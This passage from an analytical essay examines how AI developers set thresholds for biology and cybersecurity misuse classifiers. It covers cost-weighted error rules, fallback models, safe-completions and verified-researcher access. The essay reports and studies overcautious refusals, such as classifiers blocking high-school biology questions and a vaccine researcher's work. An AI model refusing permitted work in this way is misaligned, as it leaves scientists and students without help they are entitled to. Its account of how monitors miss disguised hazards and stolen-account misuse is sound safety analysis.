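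A lower threshold can flag many more hazards. In the bell-curve example with average scores three standard deviations apart, flagging 5% of legitimate exchanges instead of 0.1% raised the share of hazards flagged from 46% to 91%. The larger classifier then reviews the extra hazards, though it will miss some of them.

Computing costs limit how low the first threshold can be set. In the cascade of two classifiers, the larger one cost about three times as much per exchange as the smaller one, so escalating half of all traffic instead of a tenth would have nearly doubled the cost of the whole system. The first threshold is easier to set than the last one because a developer can work out the cost of a false alarm from its computing bill.

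### Google DeepMind's weights

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, publish the weights that they used to choose a threshold. Their probes look for misuse in cybersecurity instead of biology, but the overlap is similar, since people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The researchers measured error rates on several sets of prompts and chose the threshold that minimised

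weighted error = (w₁ × error₁ + w₂ × error₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The weights were:

- 50 for wrongly flagging ordinary traffic that has nothing to do with security
- 5 for missing an attack
- 2 for wrongly flagging a "hard negative", a harmless security question that resembles an attack, such as how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked

These weights seem to treat a false alarm as ten times worse than a miss. In fact they imply the opposite, because they apply to rates and the two rates have different denominators. If one exchange in 100,000 is hazardous, then 1% of legitimate exchanges is about 100,000 times as many as 1% of hazardous ones. With base rate b,

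C_FN ÷ C_FP = (5 ÷ 50) × (1 − b) ÷ b

which is about 10,000 when b is one in 100,000. The weights then treat one miss as being as bad as 10,000 wrong flags on ordinary traffic. If attacks were ten times as common, the ratio would be 1,000. Kramár and colleagues justify the weights partly by how rare attacks are (they write "true negatives", apparently a slip), but they don't give a base rate, so the ratio they had in mind is unknown.

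They had originally given misses a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 after seeing what they call extremely high miss rates. The table shows the test results for the same probe design under both weightings:

| Test result | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 1.6% | 11.5% |
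| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |

At a base rate of one in 100,000, the change made one miss count as much as 10,000 false positives, up from 2,000. Adjusting weights after seeing the results is sensible when nobody knows how harmful each error is, since it is easier to recognise an unacceptable miss rate than to put a number on the harm. But the final weights then describe which results the researchers could accept, and are not independent evidence of that harm. The researchers also tried hard limits on false positives, but found them confusing because the measured error jumped whenever a probe crossed the limit.

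The low weight for hard negatives may reflect how rare they are rather than indifference to security professionals. If harmless security questions made up about 4% of legitimate traffic, weights of 2 and 50 would treat a wrong flag on any legitimate question as equally bad. The researchers chose the threshold using only ordinary traffic and short attacks, so the weight of 2 affected how they scored the finished probes but not where they set the threshold.

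The probe the researchers selected flagged harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts. They consider occasional false alarms on such questions acceptable. In biology, the equivalent questions would come from vaccine researchers and toxicologists.

### Two thresholds for one probe

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model, using two thresholds. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Only prompts in between go to the language model. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, a high probe score can send an exchange for review but can't block it without the second classifier.

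The researchers chose the pair of thresholds by trying different combinations on validation data and looking for the lowest error at each level of compute. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the measured error was lower than for the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error overlapped. Sending more prompts to the language model eventually made the results worse. The probe seems to have been more reliable than the language model at very high and very low scores.

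The language model itself had no numerical threshold because it returned only a verdict, but its instructions served the same purpose. The researchers wrote eight alternatives to their original instructions, and none reduced both false positives and misses. Different wording mostly traded one error for the other, as moving a threshold does. A developer who writes instructions for a prompted classifier is therefore also choosing a tradeoff between the two.

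Google DeepMind used these findings when it deployed misuse probes in Gemini, but the paper doesn't give the thresholds of the deployed system.

### OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor

OpenAI described its monitor in the July 2025 system card (a safety report that accompanies a release) for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use software. A fast classifier first decides whether content is about biology at all. If it is, a slower reasoning model decides which category the response belongs to:

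- Weaponization covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- High-risk dual use covers practical help with developing or working with self-replicating biological agents, including for vaccines and treatments.
- Low-risk dual use covers general explanations that wouldn't enable anyone to do laboratory work.

The reasoning model is meant to separate the first two categories from all other biology. It checks user messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

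OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold so that the classifier would catch at least 95% of biology-related content in a sample resembling real traffic. In testing, it caught 96%, and about a quarter of what it escalated wasn't about biology. The classifier doesn't separate hazardous questions from harmless ones, so almost every biology question reaches the reasoning model. How often biologists are wrongly blocked therefore depends almost entirely on that model.

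OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult examples that biology experts had labelled, including borderline dual-use cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version. It caught 83.8% of the content it should have flagged, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. OpenAI says it prioritized catching dangerous content over precision, and that the system would sometimes block safe uses. The experts who tested the product before release reported 25 apparent over-refusals.

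These figures don't determine the false positive rate, because OpenAI doesn't say how many of the test examples were hazardous. The reasoning model wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless examples if half of the test was hazardous, and about 15% if a quarter was. The rate on everyday biology questions should be lower, since the test consisted of hard cases.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the current version. The company has added probes, which it calls activation classifiers, to the first tier, and an exchange goes to the second tier if any first-tier classifier flags it. For some higher-risk uses, a flag from a probe pauses the answer while another check tests whether the content is harmful. If it isn't, the answer resumes. A false alarm from the probe then only delays the answer briefly, which is another reason its threshold can be low. OpenAI doesn't publish the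 thresholds.

The same document reports the model's learned refusals in biology separately. GPT-6 Astra gave unsafe responses to 3.0% of dual-use prompts, down from 8.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it over-refused 2.2% of benign biology prompts, up from 1.1%. OpenAI had reported improvement on both kinds of error for harmful requests in general, but in biology evidently only the rate of unsafe responses improved.

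### Whether several models can share a threshold

OpenAI trains and tunes its probes separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. In *RISA*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that one hand-picked threshold can't serve every model. They tested a system that checks whether a model has refused a prompt and compares this with a score for how harmful the prompt is. A few fixed rules score the obvious cases and a probe scores the rest.

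The system uses two thresholds. If the model refuses a prompt that scores at or below the "allow" threshold, it has to try again. If the model answers a prompt that scores at or above the "refuse" threshold, the system replaces the answer with a standard refusal. Otherwise, the original response stands.

| Model | Allow threshold | Refuse threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.57 | 0.69 |
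| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | 0.70 |

A prompt that scored 0.65 would have its answer withheld on Qwen2.5-3B but not on the other two models. A refused prompt that scored 0.5 would get a second attempt on the other two models but not on Qwen2.5-3B.

To find each pair of thresholds, the researchers scored 75 harmless and 100 harmful prompts and allowed an error rate of 5% in each direction. The threshold for refusing is roughly the third-highest score among the harmless prompts, and the threshold for allowing is roughly the fifth-lowest score among the harmful ones. The 5% limits hold on average over many samples of this size, which is a weaker guarantee than the 95% certainty of the Neyman–Pearson method in the previous section. Even this weaker guarantee would need at least 999 harmless prompts to limit wrong refusals to 0.1%.

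The experiments support separate thresholds less clearly than the argument does. Two of the three models ended up with almost the same pair of thresholds. In a separate check, the researchers applied a refuse threshold of 0.70 to all three probes, which then flagged 7% to 10% of harmless prompts and 94% to 97% of harmful ones. Sharing that threshold would have made little difference to these models.

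Chang and colleagues also varied the refuse threshold by hand. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.95 reduced correct refusals on one set of harmful prompts by 10 to 17 percentage points, while wrong refusals fell by at most 3 points. They take this as a reason not to rely on a single manual choice. The result shows that a badly chosen threshold can hurt performance, but they didn't compare a well-chosen shared threshold with separate ones.

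With its own thresholds, the system made all three models refuse more harmful prompts, but it also raised wrong refusals on the harmless prompts in XSTest by 3 to 10 points. For Llama-3.2-3B, it replaced 12 of 98 good answers with refusals, well above the 5% allowance, presumably because those prompts differed from the ones used to set the threshold. These results come from small open models and general safety prompts, so they are limited evidence about biology detectors on frontier models.

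### The costs behind each procedure

The cost-weighted rule needs the two error costs, a base rate, and scores whose meaning is known. No published procedure supplies all three.

| Procedure | Error it fixes | What it leaves to vary | Published judgement about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, threshold set on WildChat | Wrong refusals, at 0.1% of general conversation | Missed hazards | None |
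| Anthropic, first classifier in the cascade | Misses, on recorded attacks | Share of traffic escalated | None |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini probes | Neither | Both errors | Weights of 50, 5 and 2, with no base rate |
| OpenAI, topic classifier | Missed biology, at 5% or less | Other content escalated | Catching more takes priority over precision |
| RISA | Both, at 5% each | How often the model's own decision stands | Equal error allowances |

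A cap doesn't specify how bad a miss is, so changes in a cap are hard to interpret. Suppose a detector's average scores for harmful and legitimate exchanges are four standard deviations apart, and one exchange in 100,000 is harmful. Flagging 0.38% of legitimate exchanges is best if a miss is about 6,900 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and flagging 0.05% is best if it is about 570 times as bad. If Anthropic's detector hadn't changed, its lower refusal rate would suggest that the company had come to regard misses as one-twelfth as serious relative to wrong refusals. A better detector is a more likely explanation, but the published rates aren't enough to confirm it.

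The procedures also differ in who benefits when a detector improves. Suppose a developer starts with that four-standard-deviation detector, which catches 82% of hazards while flagging 0.1% of legitimate exchanges, and improves it to five standard deviations:

| What the developer holds constant | Hazards caught | Legitimate exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 97% | 0.1% |
| Missed hazards | 82% | 0.002% |
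| The ratio of the two costs | 95% | 0.04% |

When a developer improves its detector but keeps a fixed cap on wrong refusals, the system catches more hazards and scientists see no change. If the developer fixes the miss rate instead, the whole improvement goes toward reducing wrong refusals. The cost-weighted rule divides the improvement between the two. Keeping the old cap with a better detector is therefore a new decision about how to weigh missed hazards against wrong refusals, even though the cap hasn't changed.

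### What a traffic-wide rate hides

Anthropic's 0.1% and 0.05% are both averages over all kinds of conversation. Biologists need to know the rate for biology, which depends on how the flags are distributed:

share of a field blocked = flag rate × share of flags that fall on the field ÷ the field's share of traffic

If biology research makes up 1% of traffic (an invented figure) and accounts for every flagged request, then flagging 0.05% of all traffic blocks 5% of biology research requests. At the 2025 system's flag rate of 0.38%, 38% of those requests would have been blocked.

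The next table varies both assumptions, with the flag rate fixed at 0.05%:

| Field's share of traffic | All flags fall on the field | Half do | A tenth do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 25% | 5% |

The smaller a field's share of traffic, the higher its block rate can be without much effect on the overall rate. If virology were 0.1% of traffic and attracted half of the flags, the system would block a quarter of virologists' exchanges even with an overall rate of 0.05%.

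A rate per exchange also understates how often a regular user will meet a refusal. At 0.05%, someone who sends 50 questions a week has about a 2.5% chance of at least one flag that week, and at 5% the chance rises to 92%. These figures assume that flags are independent, but one person's questions tend to resemble each other, so some researchers would probably meet refusals constantly and others hardly ever.

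Not every flag probably falls on biology research, since Anthropic's classifiers also cover chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and some flags are correct. But flags do concentrate there to some degree. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more benign science than their external classifier did, and the Gemini probe's much higher rate on harmless security questions is a direct measurement of the same effect in another field.

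The problem affects the choice of threshold as well as the reporting. If 1% of the conversations in a calibration sample are about biology research, a detector can flag a tenth of them and still meet a 0.1% cap on flags across the whole sample. A developer that wants to limit wrong refusals for biologists needs a separate cap, measured on a sample of legitimate biology questions.

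## Reducing wrong refusals without loosening the threshold

A developer that blocks too many legitimate biology questions can raise its threshold, but then more hazardous questions get through. It can instead build a more accurate detector, respond to flagged questions with something milder than a refusal, or apply different rules to people whose identity and work it has checked. Each option changes a different part of the expected loss per query.

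A more accurate detector catches a larger share of hazards (s) at the same false positive rate (f), or the same share at a lower rate. A milder response reduces C_FP, the harm from each false positive. Checking users divides them into groups with different base rates (b), so each group can have its own threshold.

Anthropic has used all three with Claude Fable 5 and its successors.

### The launch of Fable 5

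Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost every biology question. HLTH (2026) reported that the system redirected sensitive requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic also offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards relaxed, to a restricted group that included selected biology researchers. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, AI researchers soon objected to the rerouting, which also covered chemistry and cybersecurity.

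Anthropic explained its reasons in August. Its tests had shown that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give an attacker significant help. It cited the 2026 threat assessment by US intelligence agencies, which judged that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. It also argued that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

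These are good reasons to block advanced dual-use research. Anthropic also blocked elementary questions because its classifier couldn't yet reliably distinguish them from the ones the company was worried about.

Anthropic's safety margin compensates for that imprecision. The company places biology content on a line from clearly benign, through dual-use, to clearly harmful, and sets the boundary some way into the benign end so that uncertain cases are blocked. A less accurate detector requires a wider margin. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a developer that catches 99% of the content it wants to block must also flag 63% of everything else if the two groups' average scores are two standard deviations apart, 25% if they are three apart, and about 5% if they are four apart.

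### A test with 120 exam questions

One outside test gives an idea of how broad the blocking was. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* carries no author's name and no date. The tester took the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and sent them to Fable 5:

| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
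| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 |

The system blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to recover after hard exercise.

The 36% figure means little by itself because it depends on the subjects the tester chose. It would have been 100% if all the questions had been on high-school biology and zero if they had all been on mathematics. Also, 11 of the 43 blocks were on virology questions, which the tester expected to trigger the classifier.

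The results for individual subjects are more informative, but each rests on only 15 questions. If the 15 high-school biology questions were typical of the subject, the true block rate was probably above 78%. The document emphasises that the system blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal.

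The tester ran all of the questions only through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, at one point in time, and warns that Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model. The test used Opus 4.8, the fallback model at launch, for comparison. Anthropic had switched the fallback to Opus 5 by August, which suggests but does not confirm that the test took place before then.

### The August revision

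On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, describing in detail the benign uses it should allow. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally flagged harmful content and dual-use research.

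In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The company expected the biggest improvement in everyday questions about health and education, such as what a lab result means. It also expected Fable 5 to give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because professional dual-use requests still went to Opus 5.

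An 85% cut in wrong refusals could come from a better detector, a looser threshold or a change in the rules. Suppose a detector's average scores for content it should block and for other content are three standard deviations apart, and it catches 99% of the content it should block while flagging 25% of the rest. An 85% cut would lower that 25% to 3.75%. The developer could achieve this without missing any more of the content it should block by improving the detector until the averages were about 4.1 standard deviations apart. Only raising the score required for blocking would achieve the same cut, but the detector would miss 11% of that content instead of 1%.

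Changing the rules can also reduce fallbacks, but that reduction isn't evidence that the classifier is better at recognising hazards. If the old rules covered questions about lab results and the new ones don't, the classifier will flag fewer of those questions. The change is sensible if such questions carry almost no risk.

In its announcement, Anthropic describes new rules, a classifier that better distinguishes benign questions from dual-use ones, and a boundary closer to dual-use content. It doesn't report how many hazards the classifier missed before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much each change contributed.

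Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that users had complained about some sessions stopping mid-task as well as about the number of flags. Even after the update, one observer joked that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made.

### Anthropic's count and a biologist's count

In August, Anthropic applied the 85% figure to biology-related fallbacks in general. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the figure more narrowly, to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine.

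If biology fallbacks as a whole fell by 85% while professional dual-use questions remained blocked, those questions made up at most 15% of the fallbacks at launch. Most of the people affected would then have been students, patients and other non-specialists. If the 85% covers only elementary and medical questions, it doesn't show how common professional questions were.

Under either reading, a working biologist would have noticed a much smaller improvement. Suppose a laboratory sends 100 legitimate questions a week, 60 about professional virology and 40 about basic biology. At launch, all 100 fall back to the weaker model. After the update, the 60 virology questions still do, along with six of the basic ones. Anthropic's rules cover professional virology, so Anthropic would count only the six basic questions as false positives, down from 40 if the new rules are applied to both periods. The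 laboratory would count all 66 questions that fell back, down from 100.

Both counts are useful. Anthropic's count measures how accurately the classifier follows its rules, which the company needs to know when retraining it. The biologist's count measures how much legitimate work the whole policy obstructs. A classifier could follow its rules perfectly and still block every virologist, and retraining it on the same rules would not help them.

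### Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September with the improved biology classifier, but it still sent life-science research and development questions to Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic later released Claude Opus 5.5 with similar safeguards, so outsiders could measure how a revision affected responses to both harmful and legitimate requests.

SecureBio ran its BioTIER benchmark on Opus 5.5 before and after a change in the safeguards. The share of harmless prompts the model answered rose from 37.3% on 29 October 2026 to 56.7% on 5 November, while its refusal rate on the prompts it should refuse stayed near 99%. Youden's J, which reflects both kinds of error, therefore rose from about 0.36 to 0.56.

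SecureBio traced the change to blocks by Anthropic's system, so the model itself had probably not learned to refuse less. The result is better evidence than fewer fallbacks alone because it also covers hazardous prompts that get through. But it doesn't prove that the detector improved. BioTIER's hazardous prompts ask for dangerous help directly, and a detector may score nearly all of them far above its threshold. A developer could then raise the threshold a little and still block nearly all of them, even if disguised hazards got through more often.

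After the November improvement, Opus 5.5 still refused 43% of the harmless prompts. Anthropic's older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, had refused less than a quarter of them in the spring.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. In the model card (its safety report on the model), quoted by SecureBio, the company says it had continued to reduce false positives since Fable 5.1. The statement doesn't include a rate for biology. Access for professionals works in broadly the same way as before. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and life scientists who want its advanced biology capabilities must apply for access to Mythos.

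### Refusal and fallback

A detector makes the same mistakes whether the system refuses flagged questions or falls back to a weaker model, but a fallback usually makes each false positive less serious.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) gives some support for treating detection and response as separate choices. Bosco and Srinivasan built a system that changed a model's activations to make it refuse whenever a detector flagged a prompt. This stopped attacks no better than returning a fixed refusal message when the same detector fired, so all of the protection came from the detector. Their experiments used small open models and general harmful prompts, and both responses withheld the answer, whereas a fallback gives attackers an answer too.

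A fallback disrupts a scientist's work less when the fallback model performs about as well as the original. Anthropic tested Opus 5 and Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific computing tasks. Fable 5 had its safeguards on, and Opus 5 took over when the biology safeguards intervened. Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a difference within the margin of error. For tasks like these, researchers may have lost little by being sent to Opus 5.

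The gap was larger by November. On the same benchmark, Anthropic reports 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 58.7% for Opus 5.5. But on a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Ordinary users get Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, and for protein design those safeguards probably limit them more than the model's weaker abilities do.

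Blocked questions also don't always go to a fallback model. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, blocked questions produced an error message, and no other model answered them. The tester warns that when several AI agents work together, one such error can stop the whole job. Anthropic similarly reports that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on tasks where safeguards intervened during OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computer software.

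### How a milder response changes the best threshold

A fallback makes it reasonable to flag more questions. Suppose a fallback is a fifth as bad for a scientist as a refusal, and a missed hazard is as bad as 1,000 refusals. Suppose also that one question in 100,000 is hazardous, and that the detector's average scores for hazardous and legitimate questions are four standard deviations apart. If the system refuses flagged questions, the best threshold flags about 800 legitimate questions per million and catches 80% of hazards. If it uses the fallback instead, the best threshold flags about 3,000 and catches 89%. Legitimate questions are flagged almost four times as often, but scientists' total loss is about a quarter smaller because each flag does less harm.

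That calculation assumes that the weaker model gives attackers no useful help. If it gives them some, the developer has to compare the help they would get with the time that scientists would save. Let h be the harm that remains after a fallback, as a fraction of C_FN, and k the cost of a fallback to a legitimate user, as a fraction of C_FP. If a refusal would prevent all of the harm, falling back is better than refusing when

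p ÷ (1 − p) < (1 − k) ÷ h × C_FP ÷ C_FN

where p is the probability that the exchange is hazardous. If k is 0.2, h is 0.01 and a miss is again as bad as 1,000 refusals, a fallback is better than a refusal up to a probability of about 7%. It is better than a full answer from about 0.02%. In this example, the cheapest policy is to answer below 0.02%, fall back between the two figures and refuse above 7%.

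The choice of fallback model affects both fractions. Anthropic's switch from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 as the fallback probably made each false positive less disruptive for scientists. A stronger fallback model may also help attackers more, so a developer that upgrades has to check again that the new model is safe to use for flagged requests.

### Safe-completions

With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completions, a training method that doesn't depend on a separate detector. Earlier refusal training taught a model to judge whether a request was acceptable and then comply or refuse. Safe-completion training instead scores the model's answers. It penalises answers that break the safety rules, with larger penalties for more serious violations, and rewards safe answers for being helpful.

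A model trained this way can give a high-level answer to a dual-use biology question. This helps when a scientist and an attacker send identical text, because the model can give both the same limited answer without determining which of them is asking.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. It reported that GPT-5 was safer, especially on dual-use prompts, and that its remaining unsafe answers were less severe. OpenAI also found GPT-5 more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI found the same pattern in an experiment that isolated the training method.

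How much a user loses by getting only a general explanation depends on what they needed. A student who wants to know how a vaccine works may lose nothing, but a researcher who needs to know why a particular laboratory step keeps failing may find the explanation almost as useless as a refusal, and may spend time reading it before realizing this. With a fallback, the researcher at least gets an attempt at answering their question.

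Safe-completions don't remove the tradeoff between the two kinds of error either, because the model still has to judge how much detail is too much. GPT-6 Astra gave fewer unsafe biology answers but over-refused slightly more.

Nobody appears to have compared the three responses on the same set of biology questions. Such a comparison would need to measure how much useful help scientists and attackers each received. Counting refusals would make fallbacks and safe-completions look better than they are, because it treats a weak or incomplete answer as a success.

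### Different thresholds for verified users

Even with better detectors and milder responses, a model still treats everyone who sends the same text alike. Verifying who users are lets a developer set a higher refusal threshold for a group that contains fewer attackers.

Suppose that half of a million biology questions come from verified researchers and that one in a million of their questions is hazardous. If there are ten hazardous questions in total, nearly all of them come from unverified users, whose base rate is about one in 53,000. With the same detector and cost ratio as before, the best thresholds are:

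| Group | Base rate | Hazards caught | Legitimate questions blocked per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone under one threshold | 1 in 100,000 | 80% | 800 |
| Verified researchers | 1 in 1 million | 61% | 100 |
| Everyone else | 1 in 53,000 | 84% | 1,400 |

Overall, a system with two thresholds blocks about 740 legitimate questions, compared with 800 for a system with one, and catches slightly more hazards. But people outside the verified group are worse off. Their group now contains a higher proportion of attackers, so a developer that follows the cost-weighted rule would block their legitimate questions almost twice as often.

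Verified researchers may lose more when a system blocks them, because other models may not be good enough for their work. That raises C_FP for the group, which is another reason for a higher threshold.

### What the programmes unlock

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic designed the Mythos safeguards for professional research and development, and keeps its other safeguards in place. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, it had enrolled the programme's first participants in partnership with the US government, and only a set of US organisations could use the model. By November, it was inviting life scientists to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring.

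OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, approved institutions can get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the system still blocks help with weapons and other acute risks. The program is for selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls and what they plan to do.

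Organisations apply through OpenAI's form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, where they must prove their identity and explain how the research fits their mission. Approved uses can include vaccine development, public-health work and supervised scientific education. Applicants confirm that they have controls against misuse by their own staff, such as regular reviews of who has access and background checks where appropriate. They also need a named person to monitor insider threats, and they must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

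A third route is to give qualified users a different model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a model for tasks such as planning experiments and analysing genomic data. OpenAI launched it in April for qualified business customers in the United States and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. These organisations must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, and must limit access to approved users in secure settings.

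| Access | Who can get it | What it unlocks | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life-science professionals and organisations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards | Other safeguards remain |
| OpenAI, special access | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detailed dual-use answers | Weaponisation and other acute risks |
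| OpenAI, trusted access | Vetted organisations with a suitable research purpose | General models for approved biology work | Uses outside the approved application |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Eligible research organisations | A specialised life-science model | Access by anyone the organisation hasn't approved |

These programmes raise the refusal threshold and also change the rules about what counts as a hazard, so a vaccine question that a public system would correctly flag may be one that the verified system should answer. Neither company's description of its programme gives refusal rates for verified users, so it is unknown how many wrong refusals this prevents.

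### Intent and shared credentials

Verification can confirm that someone is a virologist at a real institute, but not that their intentions are good. Many of the scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, would have passed a check of their qualifications, and most didn't know the programme's purpose, so they couldn't have revealed it.

A trained scientist with a laboratory may also be able to do more harm with a dangerous answer than a novice. If verified users are one-tenth as likely to send a hazardous question but could do ten times as much damage with the answer, the two effects cancel out, and the cost-weighted rule gives them the same threshold as everyone else unless wrong refusals harm them more.

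This objection is a reason to keep some safeguards on for verified users. It is weaker against existing programmes, which check more than identity. OpenAI examines the institution's controls and intended use, continues to monitor for abuse and still blocks help with weapons. Those checks would work better against a lone insider in a well-run laboratory than against a state that controls the laboratory and can arrange its paperwork.

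Credentials can also reach someone else through theft or a colleague's carelessness, and one compromised account can substantially raise a small group's base rate. In the earlier example, verified researchers send half a million questions, of which fewer than one on average is hazardous. If an attacker uses one of their accounts to send 20 hazardous questions, the group's base rate rises to about one in 25,000, four times the rate for all users. The higher threshold would let through about eight of the 20, compared with four under the shared threshold.

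OpenAI's requirements for access reviews and reporting within 24 hours, along with Anthropic's data retention, can limit how long a stolen account remains useful, but they can't undo the first dangerous answer. That is a good reason to keep blocking the most hazardous requests, even for verified users.

### Students and less-connected laboratories

The people most likely to fail verification aren't necessarily the most dangerous. An independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them, and a small laboratory may have no one to monitor insider threats. OpenAI's terms allow supervised education, so a student can qualify through a university, but the university has to apply and accept the obligations. These include covering certain costs if someone misuses the university's access, unless the university is a government body that can't legally agree to this.

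Even programmes meant to widen access tend to start with people at established institutions. In August 2026, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world. Applicants had to be principal investigators (heads of research groups) or equivalent at an academic or non-profit institution, and could then add other members of their laboratories. The offer didn't unlock advanced biology, and biologists and chemists who joined were still limited to Opus-class models.

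A vaccine researcher in Nigeria has described the practical effects these restrictions can have. After a resurgence of Lassa fever, the federal government called on scientists to develop vaccines. The researcher's laboratory works with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and wanted to display fragments of the Lassa virus on them to provoke an immune response. Choosing the fragments involved comparing the genomes of strains circulating in Nigeria.

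The researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for help. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the work as sensitive and limited their answers. DeepSeek gave substantially more help, which the researcher used to design the fragments that are now ready for laboratory evaluation. The safeguards didn't stop the project, but they pushed a public-health researcher away from ChatGPT and Claude.

This is one person's experience, and it doesn't include the prompts or model versions that others would need to check whether the refusals followed the companies' rules. The refusals may well have followed them. The United States regulates Lassa virus as a select agent, so a benchmark that labels requests by organism would class this vaccine work as dual-use and count a refusal as correct.

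Lassa fever is endemic in parts of West Africa, so scientists there have particular reason to study the virus, which triggers these safeguards. If their laboratories are less likely to have a service agreement with an American AI company or a formal insider-threat programme, they face the strict threshold more often and have fewer ways to get an exemption. Opening GPT-Rosalind to organisations outside the United States removed one barrier, but a laboratory that can't meet the institutional requirements still has to use the public system or another developer's model.

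## Keeping a threshold valid after release

A developer sets a threshold using the traffic and the model it has at the time. After release, users bring new questions and new kinds of documents, and the developer replaces models and rewrites rules. These changes can greatly alter the share of biologists that an unchanged threshold blocks, or the share of hazards it misses.

### What can change

A difference between the data used to build or tune a detector and the traffic it meets is called a distribution shift. Some shifts mainly block more scientists, while others let more hazards through:

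| What changes | Example | Error that tends to rise |
|---|---|---|
| What users ask | An outbreak prompts thousands of ordinary questions about one virus | Wrong refusals, or misses if hazardous requests stop resembling the training examples |
| The base rate | Hazardous questions become more common | Neither error rate, but the number of misses |
| The form of the input | Long documents, long conversations, output from an agent's tools | Misses if the detector averages over the text, wrong refusals if it reacts to the highest-scoring passage |
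| The developer's own system | A new model, detector or set of rules | Either |

A change in the base rate of hazardous questions can make the threshold wrong even if neither error rate changes. If hazardous questions went from ten in a million to 100, a detector that misses 5% of them would miss an average of five per million questions instead of 0.5. In the earlier example, where the detector's average scores are four standard deviations apart, the best threshold would then block about 5,000 legitimate questions per million instead of 800, so a developer that kept the old threshold would refuse too few questions.

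The other changes can alter the scores or the resulting errors. Agents also increase the number of chances for a detector error. If a detector wrongly flags 0.05% of exchanges and an agent needs 200 exchanges to finish a task, about one task in ten will trigger at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

Developers often change their systems. On a help page, Anthropic says it has been "iterating on safeguards" since launching Fable 5. In June 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers to respond to new threats. The spokesperson was discussing safeguards on AI development, but a biology detector can become stricter for the same reason.

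### Long documents and conversations

Kramár and colleagues tested how well misuse probes for Gemini work when the form of the input changes. They studied cybersecurity, but biologists also give models long papers and data files.

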